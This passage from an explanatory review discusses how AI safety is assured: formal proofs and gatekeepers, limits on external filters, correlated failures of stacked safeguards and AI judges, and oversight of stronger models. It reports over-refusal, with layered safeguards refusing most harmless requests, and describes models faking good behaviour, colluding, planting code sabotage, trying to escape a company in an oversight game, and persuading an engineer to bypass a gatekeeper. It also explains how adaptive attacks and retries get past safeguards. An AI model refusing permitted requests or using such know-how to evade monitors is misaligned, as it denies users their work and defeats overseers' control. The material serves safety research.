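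A specification can also leave out something people care about. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) models a contest between an attacker and the defender of a computer network. For five versions of the network, it proves that the defender has a strategy that always meets the safety requirement, whatever the attacker does within the rules. When attackers and defenders were then trained against each other, an average of 80.7% of machines stayed free of compromise in one version and only 22.7% in another, although the same guarantee had been proved for both. The paper also proves that taking moves away from the attacker never makes the defender's task harder, so underestimating the attacker can make the guarantee easier to prove.

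These examples had specifications, but nobody knows how to write one for many of the harms people fear from AI, such as manipulation or help with a weapon. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable, and writing a specification requires choosing one position. Ammann accepts that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and that people must examine these most carefully.

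Supporters reply that proof is still valuable where a specification is possible, and software is the best example. A program's rules are exact, and its world model can be much smaller than a drone's. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, engineers built systems from formally verified components, including seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Ammann, these components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew too quickly with the size of the software.

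Supporters also want to avoid proving anything about the AI model itself. An untrusted model can propose a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe. A small trusted program, called a gatekeeper, carries out the plan only if the proof is valid, so the model can be incomprehensible or even hostile. This works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. To show that a controller keeps a machine stable, a model might search for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the machine settles, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding one can be very hard, but the gatekeeper only has to confirm that the quantity falls everywhere in the region where stability is claimed.

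The gatekeeper avoids the problem of the AI model's size, but the other objections still apply because it needs the same world model and specification as before. It also has to control every way the AI model can affect the world. A gatekeeper for a power grid can reject an unsafe switching plan, but it offers no protection if the AI model persuades an engineer to bypass it.

### ARIA's programme

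The largest test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a programme run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It had a budget of £59 million and originally aimed to build a platform for world models, specifications and checkable proofs. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dalrymple hoped that demonstrations in important industries would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

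In November 2025, the programme cancelled a phase in which a dedicated team would have developed the machine learning for this work. ARIA (2025) explained that frontier models had improved so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without that team. The agency moved the phase's £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The revised plan of May 2026 therefore focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

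ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call for proposals opened in September 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027. The programme has therefore shifted from proving that advanced AI is safe to using AI to make other systems safer.

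There is some evidence that AI can reduce the effort that verification takes. Claude Opus 4.8, directed by two researchers over two months, did most of the work on vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, and had no penalised answers.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

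Under Rice's theorem (1953), the best-known limit on checking software, no program can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property is true of all programs or of none. For example, someone with a perfect checker for whether a program ever deletes a file could use it to tell whether any program Q ever finishes. They would write a new program that simulates Q without deleting any files, then deletes one if Q finishes, and run the checker on that new program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide whether Q finishes for every Q.

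The theorem is about arbitrary programs with unlimited time and memory. A neural network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of limited length always finishes, so in principle someone could check every input, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required. The theorem applies more directly to an agent that can write and run programs of any length. Even then, a checker that sometimes answers "unknown" can be useful if the operator treats that answer as a refusal. Developers can also write a program with its proof in mind from the start, as seL4's developers did.

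Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove limits on filters that inspect a model's prompts or answers from outside. Their results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions about time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, and one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. A filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size.

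| What the filter inspects | Condition on the model | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None beyond its special design | Time-lock puzzles exist | All that run much faster than the model |
| Prompts | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist | All efficient filters |
| Prompts | Has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters |
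| Answers | Special design, with a matching definition of harm | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, even slower than the model |

In each case, there is a possible model for which the filter can't tell harmful prompts or answers from innocent ones. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems are narrower than this conclusion, because they show only that such models can exist, not that any commercial model is one of them. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a system built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

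The theorems also leave several defences possible. A developer who can inspect a model's parameters and activations can use more than an external filter. The first result doesn't cover a prompt filter as powerful as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who had such a filter and trusted it would still use the untrusted model. The result for answers matters only where harm is hard to recognise. The results for prompts apply only if the filter lets nearly all innocent prompts through and those prompts are highly varied. They don't cover a system that accepts only a short list of fixed requests, but such a system can do much less than a general-purpose model.

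## Why several safeguards often fail together

Testing, interpretability and proof each leave the failure rate of a general-purpose model either unknown or too high, so developers combine several imperfect safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the techniques fail independently, and harm requires all ten to fail, their failure rates multiply and the chance of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Three such techniques would be enough to reach Nanda's 99.9%. If all ten always fail together, the chance of harm stays at 10%, and the developer would be safer with a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

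### The arithmetic of joint misses

Suppose two safeguards have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the shares of harmful cases that they let through. Their joint miss rate, the share that both let through, is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss cases independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. The formula is exact, because it follows from the definition of correlation.

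Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases would jointly miss 1% if they were independent. The square root in the formula is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.43 adds 0.43 × 0.09, or 3.9 percentage points, raising the joint miss rate to 4.9%. The second layer then catches about half of what the first one misses, instead of nine-tenths. A correlation of 0.43 is realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports it as the median between AI models that judged whether an agent's actions were dangerous.

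Correlation does more damage as the layers get better:

| Miss rate of each layer | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate if ρ = 0.1 | Joint rate if ρ = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.44% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.043% |

In the bottom row, multiplying the miss rates gives a joint miss rate of one in a million, but with a correlation of 0.43 the true rate is 430 times higher. When miss rates are this low, the joint rate is roughly ρ times the miss rate of one layer. The correlation would have to be no higher than about 0.001 to keep the joint rate to no more than two in a million. By the 3/p rule, confirming that rate directly would take about 1.5 million harmful cases without a joint miss.

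A low correlation can also be misleading when the two miss rates are far apart. If one layer misses 1% of cases and the other misses 50%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.10. At that value the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

Engineers of industrial equipment plan for common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards. They use the beta factor, which Yang describes as the probability that, when one safeguard fails, a common cause disables the others too. If one safeguard fails 1 in every 1,000 times it is needed and the beta factor is 10%, then all the safeguards will fail together about 1 in every 10,000 times, however many there are.

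False alarms accumulate as developers add layers, because a harmless request gets through only if no layer blocks it. If each of n layers wrongly blocks a share f of harmless requests, independently of the others, together they block

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If false alarms were independent, ten layers with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would block 9.6% of harmless requests, and ten with a rate of 5% would block 40%. Correlation reduces this total, since layers that all block the same harmless requests block no more than one of them would alone. A developer would therefore like safeguards that miss different attacks but raise the same false alarms. However, a safeguard that works very differently from the rest is likely to raise different false alarms as well as miss different attacks.

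### Why separately built parts fail on the same cases

The best-known evidence that the versions in fault-tolerant software do not fail independently is an experiment Knight and Leveson published in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that 27 programmers at two universities wrote programs to the same specification without communicating. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million inputs and found an average failure rate of 0.07%. If two average programs failed independently, both would fail on about one input in two million. The programs failed together far more often than independence predicts, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

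The programs shared no code, but the programmers who wrote them had similar training and worked from the same specification. Programmers with the same background tend to misread a specification in the same way, and an ambiguous sentence can mislead all of them.

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had shown that programs would fail together even without such shared mistakes, as long as some inputs are harder than others. Their argument applies to safeguards as well. Let θ be the difficulty of a case, meaning the probability that a safeguard of a certain kind misses it. Suppose that two safeguards of this kind fail independently on any particular case. They both miss it with probability θ², and averaging over all cases gives

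joint miss rate = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ, and Var(θ) is its variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between cases. The joint rate equals p² only if every case is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 80% of harmful requests are easy and no layer misses them, while the other 20% are hard and each layer independently misses half of them. Each layer then misses 10% of harmful requests overall. Two layers both miss a quarter of the hard requests, so their joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. The formula gives the same answer, with 1% from p² and 4% from the variance. Ten such layers would jointly miss 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one request in 5,000, rather than the one in ten billion expected if all their misses were independent. If 1% of requests defeat every layer, adding layers cannot bring the joint miss rate below 1%.

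In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) gives this result for safeguards of different kinds, with a covariance in place of the variance. The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other, but it can also be negative, as Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989. For example, suppose half of all harmful requests are in code and half are in plain language. One layer misses 20% of the coded requests and none of the plain ones, and a second layer does the reverse. Each layer misses 10% of requests overall, but no request gets past both.

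Programs written by AI also tend to fail together. Ghanem reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 models. The programs again shared many failures, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Ghanem also describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues combined programs from five models by majority vote and got less than half the improvement they would have got if the programs had failed independently.

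### Similar mistakes by different models

Many safeguards are language models or depend on one. Their developers train them on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base model, and use similar methods to make them safe. Ghanem argues that two organisations can be formally separate and still have the same blind spots, because both rely on the same model or training data. Verification standards cover the organisations, so applying them can fail to reveal this shared dependence.

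Tests on ordinary questions support this concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. On one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated relationship. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

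At least one of those 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. That figure is closer to how layered safeguards work, since one layer is enough to block a request. All 15 models were wrong on the other 1.6%. If 15 models each got 30% of questions wrong and their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on about one question in 70 million.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. None of these experiments measured safeguards, and models that share a misconception about Colombian law will not necessarily miss the same attacks. But the results make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies make errors independently.

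Ghanem points out that a human reviewer who reads a model's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent of the model. Even experts check less carefully when an automated system is usually right. If a monitor wrongly clears a dangerous action and passes it on with a reassuring explanation, the reviewer may be more likely to miss it than if there had been no monitor.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

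Yang measured these correlations in safeguards for AI agents. Before an agent runs a command or changes a file, each layer checks the proposed action and allows it, warns about it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that detect dangerous patterns in the text. The other four were AI judges: GPT-5.5 and the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. Yang ran all five on 1,119 actions, including 560 that a safeguard should block.

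| Pair of layers | Separate miss rates | Predicted joint rate | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (Haiku and Opus) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Fixed rules and one judge (Opus) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Multiplying separate miss rates gave a good estimate of how often the fixed rules and a judge would both miss a dangerous action, but for the two judges it was off by a factor of nearly five. All five layers together missed two of the 560 dangerous actions, or 1 in 280, while multiplication predicts about 1 in 280,000. Two misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the prediction was about a thousand times too low, so it can't support a safety claim.

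Yang converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

where P is the measured joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Haiku and Opus come to about 1.3 layers. Across all the pairs, when Yang counted an action sent for review as a miss, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and fixed rules with a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. Using judges from different companies made little difference: GPT-5.5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were worth 1.26.

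A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much protection it added. Yang added a set of patterns for cloud services to the fixed rules, which cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%. But any three of the judges together already caught every extra dangerous action that the new patterns caught, so the protection from the whole stack stayed the same.

The results also depend on what happens to actions sent for review. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the lowest of the five, if a reviewer stops all 47, and 9.8% if they go ahead without review. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so reported results both ways.

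The good result for fixed rules has several limits. It rests on seven joint misses, and the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Before collecting the new judgments, Yang set a statistical standard for establishing independence, and the results did not meet it. Many of the test actions also came from the project that developed the rules, and the project had used some of them to improve the rules. On a separate set of cases, involving cloud accounts and other areas the rules were not written for, the rule layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, compared with about 6% on the other two sets. A layer with that miss rate can only roughly halve the number of dangerous actions that get past the other layer, even if the two fail independently.

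Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on dangerous commands from another research team. The rules missed 77% of these commands, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The rules' misses and each judge's misses were now only about halfway between independent and completely overlapping.

None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then concentrate on deceiving the judges. Yang warns that a pair of safeguards that works as well as two independent layers on ordinary cases may offer much less protection against such an attacker.

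During the experiment, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of questions. Such a substitution would matter to any operator, and for 36 of those batches the only sign of it was a field in the log. Yang later repeated the tests with fixed model versions, including an older version of Sonnet. Sonnet's miss rate fell from 17% to 4%, but the difference between pairs of judges and pairs with fixed rules remained.

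### Safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did use adaptive attackers in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. These were a guard model that classifies requests and answers, two probes of Vicuna's activations, two filters for unusual text, an instruction that encourages Vicuna to refuse, and a method that runs Vicuna on several altered copies of a request and takes a vote. They then ran automated attacks, adjusted to each safeguard, to obtain 100 kinds of harmful answer.

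Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that people easily confuse:

- how often the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker can write a new prompt for each
- how often one particular prompt gets past both
- how often an attacker succeeds against the complete stack

The formula for two layers describes only how often one prompt gets past both layers. Testing each safeguard separately with an adaptive attacker measures the first quantity, and Alotaibi and Ahmed show that it can't substitute for either of the others.

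When the attacker wrote new prompts for each safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed found no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond what the model and the requests already explain. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When they attacked the model repeatedly with no safeguards, the results had an average correlation of 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty.

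Differences in difficulty account for much of the correlation, as Eckhardt and Lee's result would suggest. Some harmful answers were easier to obtain from Vicuna than others, whichever safeguard was in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that these differences explain 71% of the average correlation by one method and 83% by another. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the first method gave only 34%. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty. The share explained by difficulty is therefore uncertain, but substantial in both experiments.

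Some of the correlations arose because the safeguards had little or no effect. In a test of every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts, the guard model blocked 786, two others blocked 30 and 7, and two blocked none. The two that blocked none had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither had any effect. Anyone measuring correlations between safeguards should therefore also record what the model does without them, so that two inactive layers are not mistaken for two layers with the same weakness.

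A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but hardly any of those would have worked without the probe. On Vicuna, the same kind of probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts the attacker had adapted to it. The other probe distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so it had largely learned to recognise topics.

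The guard model provided most of the protection, reducing the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time with one-thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who multiplies miss rates measured under different attacks may therefore get a meaningless number.

To see how the other layers combined, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model and attacked the remaining six together:

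| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Best single layer of the six | 64.7% |
| Six layers, estimated from separate tests | 47.3% |
| Six layers, attacked together | 57.3% |

The estimate in the third row is the share of harmful requests that succeeded against every layer separately. Unlike simple multiplication, it allows for overlap between the layers, but it was still ten percentage points too low. The estimate was also too low for four pairs of layers, none of which did better than its stronger member alone. With the guard model included, success rates were too low to show whether the estimate was accurate.

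Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, since some layers change the prompt or the conditions under which the model answers. Random variation in the attack could also explain part of the gap. If two runs against the unprotected model each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67%. An estimate of the attack's success rate from separate tests would then be seven percentage points too low even if both safeguards did nothing, and the gaps for the four pairs were seven to nine points. Under either explanation, separate tests make the stack look stronger than it is.

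The stack refused more harmless requests than the separate tests suggested. Without any safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the seven layers were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of the requests. The complete stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. It also refused 398 of 400 requests in a second set, which was designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

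Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only single requests, on two 2023 models with about 7 billion parameters each. Current commercial models refuse far more reliably, and their safeguards may interact differently. Their method also gives the least information about the best safeguards, which matter most for high reliability, because a layer that almost never fails produces too few misses to show whether they coincide with those of another layer.

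### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Safeguards such as filters and judges work around a finished model. Developers also layer techniques meant to give the model itself safe behaviour, and these could fail together as well. Dung and Mai compared seven of them:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer.
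- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces most of those ratings with ones from another model, which follows written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act.
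- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result.

For each technique, they judged whether each of seven conditions could make it fail. The table groups their verdicts by condition. "Feedback" refers to both kinds of reinforcement learning. The "unclear" column includes three verdicts where their own table and text conflict.

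| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
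| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | Feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Safety training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all their weaknesses. They are also cheap and fit easily into current training methods, so a developer who combines the most convenient techniques may get little extra protection. Debate and representation engineering look more complementary, because only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, or that the two can be combined.

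Dung and Mai call this analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Its verdicts are their own judgements, based on arguments and other people's research, and they did not measure any correlations. A shared condition means only that both techniques have some chance of failing when it occurs, and they could still fail in different cases. The table is more useful as a list of possible common causes to investigate than as an estimate of joint failure.

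### What a correlated layer still adds

Correlation is not a reason to give up on layers. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, it shrinks the benefit of a second layer but does not remove it. Adding a second layer lowers the joint miss rate by

p₁ × (1 − the probability that the second layer misses a case the first has missed)

Adding a second layer helps whenever it catches anything that the first one misses. In Yang's experiment, adding Opus to Haiku cut the share of missed actions from 10.5% to 5.2%, despite the correlation of 0.43. For a company that wants fewer accidents, that reduction is well worth paying for.

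The same formula helps a developer choose between layers. Suppose the existing layer misses 10% of harmful cases. One candidate for the second layer also misses 10%, but independently, so together they miss 1%. Another candidate misses only 5%, but the existing layer misses all of those cases too, so together they miss 5%. Adding the first candidate therefore lets through one-fifth as many harmful cases, even though it misses twice as many on its own. Dung and Mai similarly think researchers should often favour techniques that fail in unusual ways over more dependable techniques that fail in the usual ones.

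The benefit still has to justify the false alarms. In the experiment on Vicuna, the six layers without the guard model lowered attack success by about seven percentage points compared with the best of them alone. They also refused 82% of harmless requests, which is too many for a commercial product.

To claim high reliability, a developer must measure the joint miss rate of the complete stack, which takes as many test cases as measuring the miss rate of a single system. Yang's test included 560 dangerous actions. Even if the five layers had caught every one, the 3/p rule would have supported an upper limit on the joint miss rate of only about 1 in 190.

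## How layered defences fail suddenly

A measured joint miss rate applies only to the attackers, number of attempts and workload in the test. A small change in any of these can raise the rate many times over. Because of this threshold effect, a stack of safeguards can have a clean record until shortly before it fails.

### Attackers who improve against every layer

Suppose five independent layers each miss 30% of attacks, so their joint miss rate is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If attackers then get access to a more capable AI model and each layer misses 90%, the joint rate rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Each layer's miss rate has tripled, but the joint rate has risen 3⁵ = 243-fold. With n layers, multiplying every miss rate by k multiplies the joint rate by kⁿ, so adding layers lowers the initial joint rate but makes it more sensitive to the attackers' ability.

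Using very different layers does not necessarily prevent this. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, has seven layers that draw on five fields, including network security and aviation safety. It argues that layers which examine different features of an input have little overlap, and it multiplies their miss rates by assuming independence, which it calls idealised. But a cleverer attacker may be better at deceiving all seven. If every miss rate tripled and the layers still failed independently, the joint rate would rise 2,187-fold.

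A developer who doesn't know how capable the attackers are must also treat the layers as correlated. Suppose five layers each miss 1% of attacks by ordinary attackers and 90% of attacks by a highly capable one, and there is a 1% chance that the next attacker is highly capable. Each layer's average miss rate is then 1.89%, and multiplying the five rates gives about 1 in 400 million. The true joint rate is about 1 in 170, almost entirely because of the highly capable attackers. If the developer learns that one layer has failed, the chance that the attacker is highly capable rises from 1% to 48%, which makes the other layers much more likely to fail too. This is Eckhardt and Lee's result again, with attackers of varying ability instead of cases of varying difficulty.

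A layer whose strength does not depend on the attacker's AI limits how much the whole defence can weaken. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, and multiplies the chances of success at each. If one stage stays very hard, even large improvements at the others may barely raise the total. Suppose four of the five layers in the first example go from missing 30% of attacks to missing 90%, while the fifth stays at 1%. The joint miss rate rises 81-fold, from 0.008% to 0.66%, but it cannot exceed 1%. The hard stage has to be hard by every route, because an attacker needs only one that works.

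These figures come from a model with invented miss rates. They show how steep the rise can be, but not how much a new AI model would weaken real safeguards.

### One strong layer or many weak ones

A layer might stop every attacker below a certain strength and no attacker above it. An attacker stronger than the strongest layer then gets through the whole stack, and the weaker layers stop no one the strongest layer would miss. Suppose 90% of attackers are below strength 5 on some scale, 9% between 5 and 8, and 1% above 8. Six layers that each stop attackers up to strength 5 let through 10%, although multiplying their miss rates gives one in a million. A single layer that stops attackers up to strength 8 lets through only 1%.

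Some critics of defence in depth conclude that a defender with a limited budget should often build one very strong layer. They argue that no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out government hackers who know of flaws nobody else has found. More layers also interact in more ways, so mistakes in the safety argument are harder to spot. For superintelligence, they would much prefer a single, fairly simple argument in which people can check every step. They also worry that researchers who find that problem too hard will build many small safeguards instead of trying to solve it.

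Safety engineers reply that defence in depth calls for a second barrier because even an excellent one sometimes fails, and that it was never an argument for weak barriers. The critics answer that money spent on the second barrier is not available for the first. They accept, though, that strong arguments for the safety of superintelligence are hard to find and could contain a hidden flaw. They also accept that a layer that can't stop attackers may still delay them, use up their resources and warn the defender.

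The critics are right if a layer's miss rate jumps from 0 to 100% once attackers reach a certain strength. If it rises gradually, extra layers still help against attackers of intermediate strength. The experiment on Vicuna supports the critics to some extent, since the guard model provided far more protection than the other six layers together.

### Oversight and the capability gap

AI developers hope that weaker, trusted models can supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of such supervision changes with the gap in ability. They set guard models against attacker models in four games and gave each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role. If G is the guard's rating and A is the attacker's, then

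P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − G)/400))

This curve is smooth, but stacking several guards makes it much steeper. The last column below is a calculation that assumes five equally skilled guards fail independently. Engels and colleagues did not test stacked guards.

| Guard's rating relative to the attacker's | Miss rate of one guard | Joint miss rate of five guards |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points higher | 9% | 1 in 161,000 |
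| Equal | 50% | 1 in 32 |
| 400 points lower | 91% | 62% |

For a single guard to win 99.9% of the time, it would need a rating about 1,200 points above the attacker's.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues compared them with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off once it can't play any better. A simple counting game followed this pattern. In the four oversight games, the guards and attackers improved at different rates:

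- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. Both sides improved with general ability, the villagers faster.
- In Debate, the guard is the judge. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.
- In Backdoor Code, a guard inspects programs for hidden sabotage. Attackers improved faster than guards, but only because the more capable ones more often wrote sabotage that worked. Working sabotage from a more capable model was no harder to detect.
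- In Wargames, a model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the result. Monitors improved and escapers hardly did.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the attacker's general rating were 400 points above the guard's. The estimates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they fall further for stronger attackers. The Debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

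The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Small steps make each round easier for the supervising model, but every round has to succeed. If each of ten rounds succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed only about 90% of the time. In games that favour the attacker, the calculations suggest that a single step is best.

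Engels and colleagues observed the win rates, but their estimates for large gaps assume that the fitted lines continue. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did not win much more than 50% of the time against the weakest guards, so the 10.0% appears to describe a wider gap than any the researchers tested. They also instructed the models to deceive, and a model that tried to escape without being told to might behave differently. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a 2024 study that similarly found that weak models can judge stronger ones under some conditions, but not when the gap is too large. Developers cannot tell from either result how large a gap a particular monitor can handle.

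### Many attempts

A small joint miss rate may be enough against one attempt but not against thousands. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, distinguished two ways of using layers. In a blockade, the defender relies on at least one layer to stop each attack. In a delay strategy, every layer may eventually fail, and the defender relies on detecting the attacker first. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, used these models to ask what happens if AI lets attackers make huge numbers of varied attempts. For a blockade with n independent layers that each miss a share p of attacks, the probability of at least one breach in N independent attempts is

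L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

With five layers, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Miss rate of each layer | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 27% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 91% | over 99.9% |

L rises sharply near p = N^(−1/n), where an average of one breach is expected and L is about 63%. With five layers, this is a miss rate of 25% per layer for 1,000 attempts and 6.3% for a million.

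Extra layers raise the miss rate at which a breach becomes likely, but they also make the shift from unlikely to likely more sudden. With a single layer, the miss rate must rise 22-fold to take the probability of a breach from 10% to 90%. With five layers, a rise of 85% is enough, and with ten, 36%. A defender with ten layers therefore has less warning as the layers weaken than one with a single layer.

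Lohn emphasises what the same formula means for defenders. When breaches are unlikely, the number of attempts a stack can withstand is about L/pⁿ, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the probability of a breach at about 0.1% for five attempts. Adding 17 more layers would keep it there for five million attempts. That many layers may be impractical, since Lohn notes that each one can slow down work, annoy users or cost money.

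Both conclusions assume that the layers fail independently. If they don't, the defender should replace pⁿ with the measured joint miss rate. Yang's five layers together missed 2 of 560 dangerous actions. At that rate, 1,000 attempts as varied as those actions would have a 97% chance of including at least one success. The attempts must also be independent. A thousand copies of the same computer worm usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, so they count as little more than one attempt. Lohn worries that AI agents could make each attempt different.

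Repeated attempts can defeat some current safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, refused some tasks in a cybersecurity test, but testers got past the refusals with only a few more attempts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model's developer had relied on few safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about a well-defended commercial service.

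The same arithmetic applies to supervision over time. If each new round of oversight has a probability q of failing permanently, and rounds are τ apart, Engels and colleagues give the probability of still having control after time t as (1 − q)^(t/τ). With one round a week and a failure probability of 0.1% per round, which matches Nanda's 99.9%, that probability falls to one half after about 13 years.

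### Attackers who learn

So far, an attacker has had to get past every layer in the same attempt, which takes p^(−n) attempts on average. With five layers that each miss 10% of attacks, that is 100,000 attempts. An attacker who can reuse whatever worked against one layer can instead defeat the layers one at a time. Lohn puts the number of attempts needed at about

n(1 − p)/p

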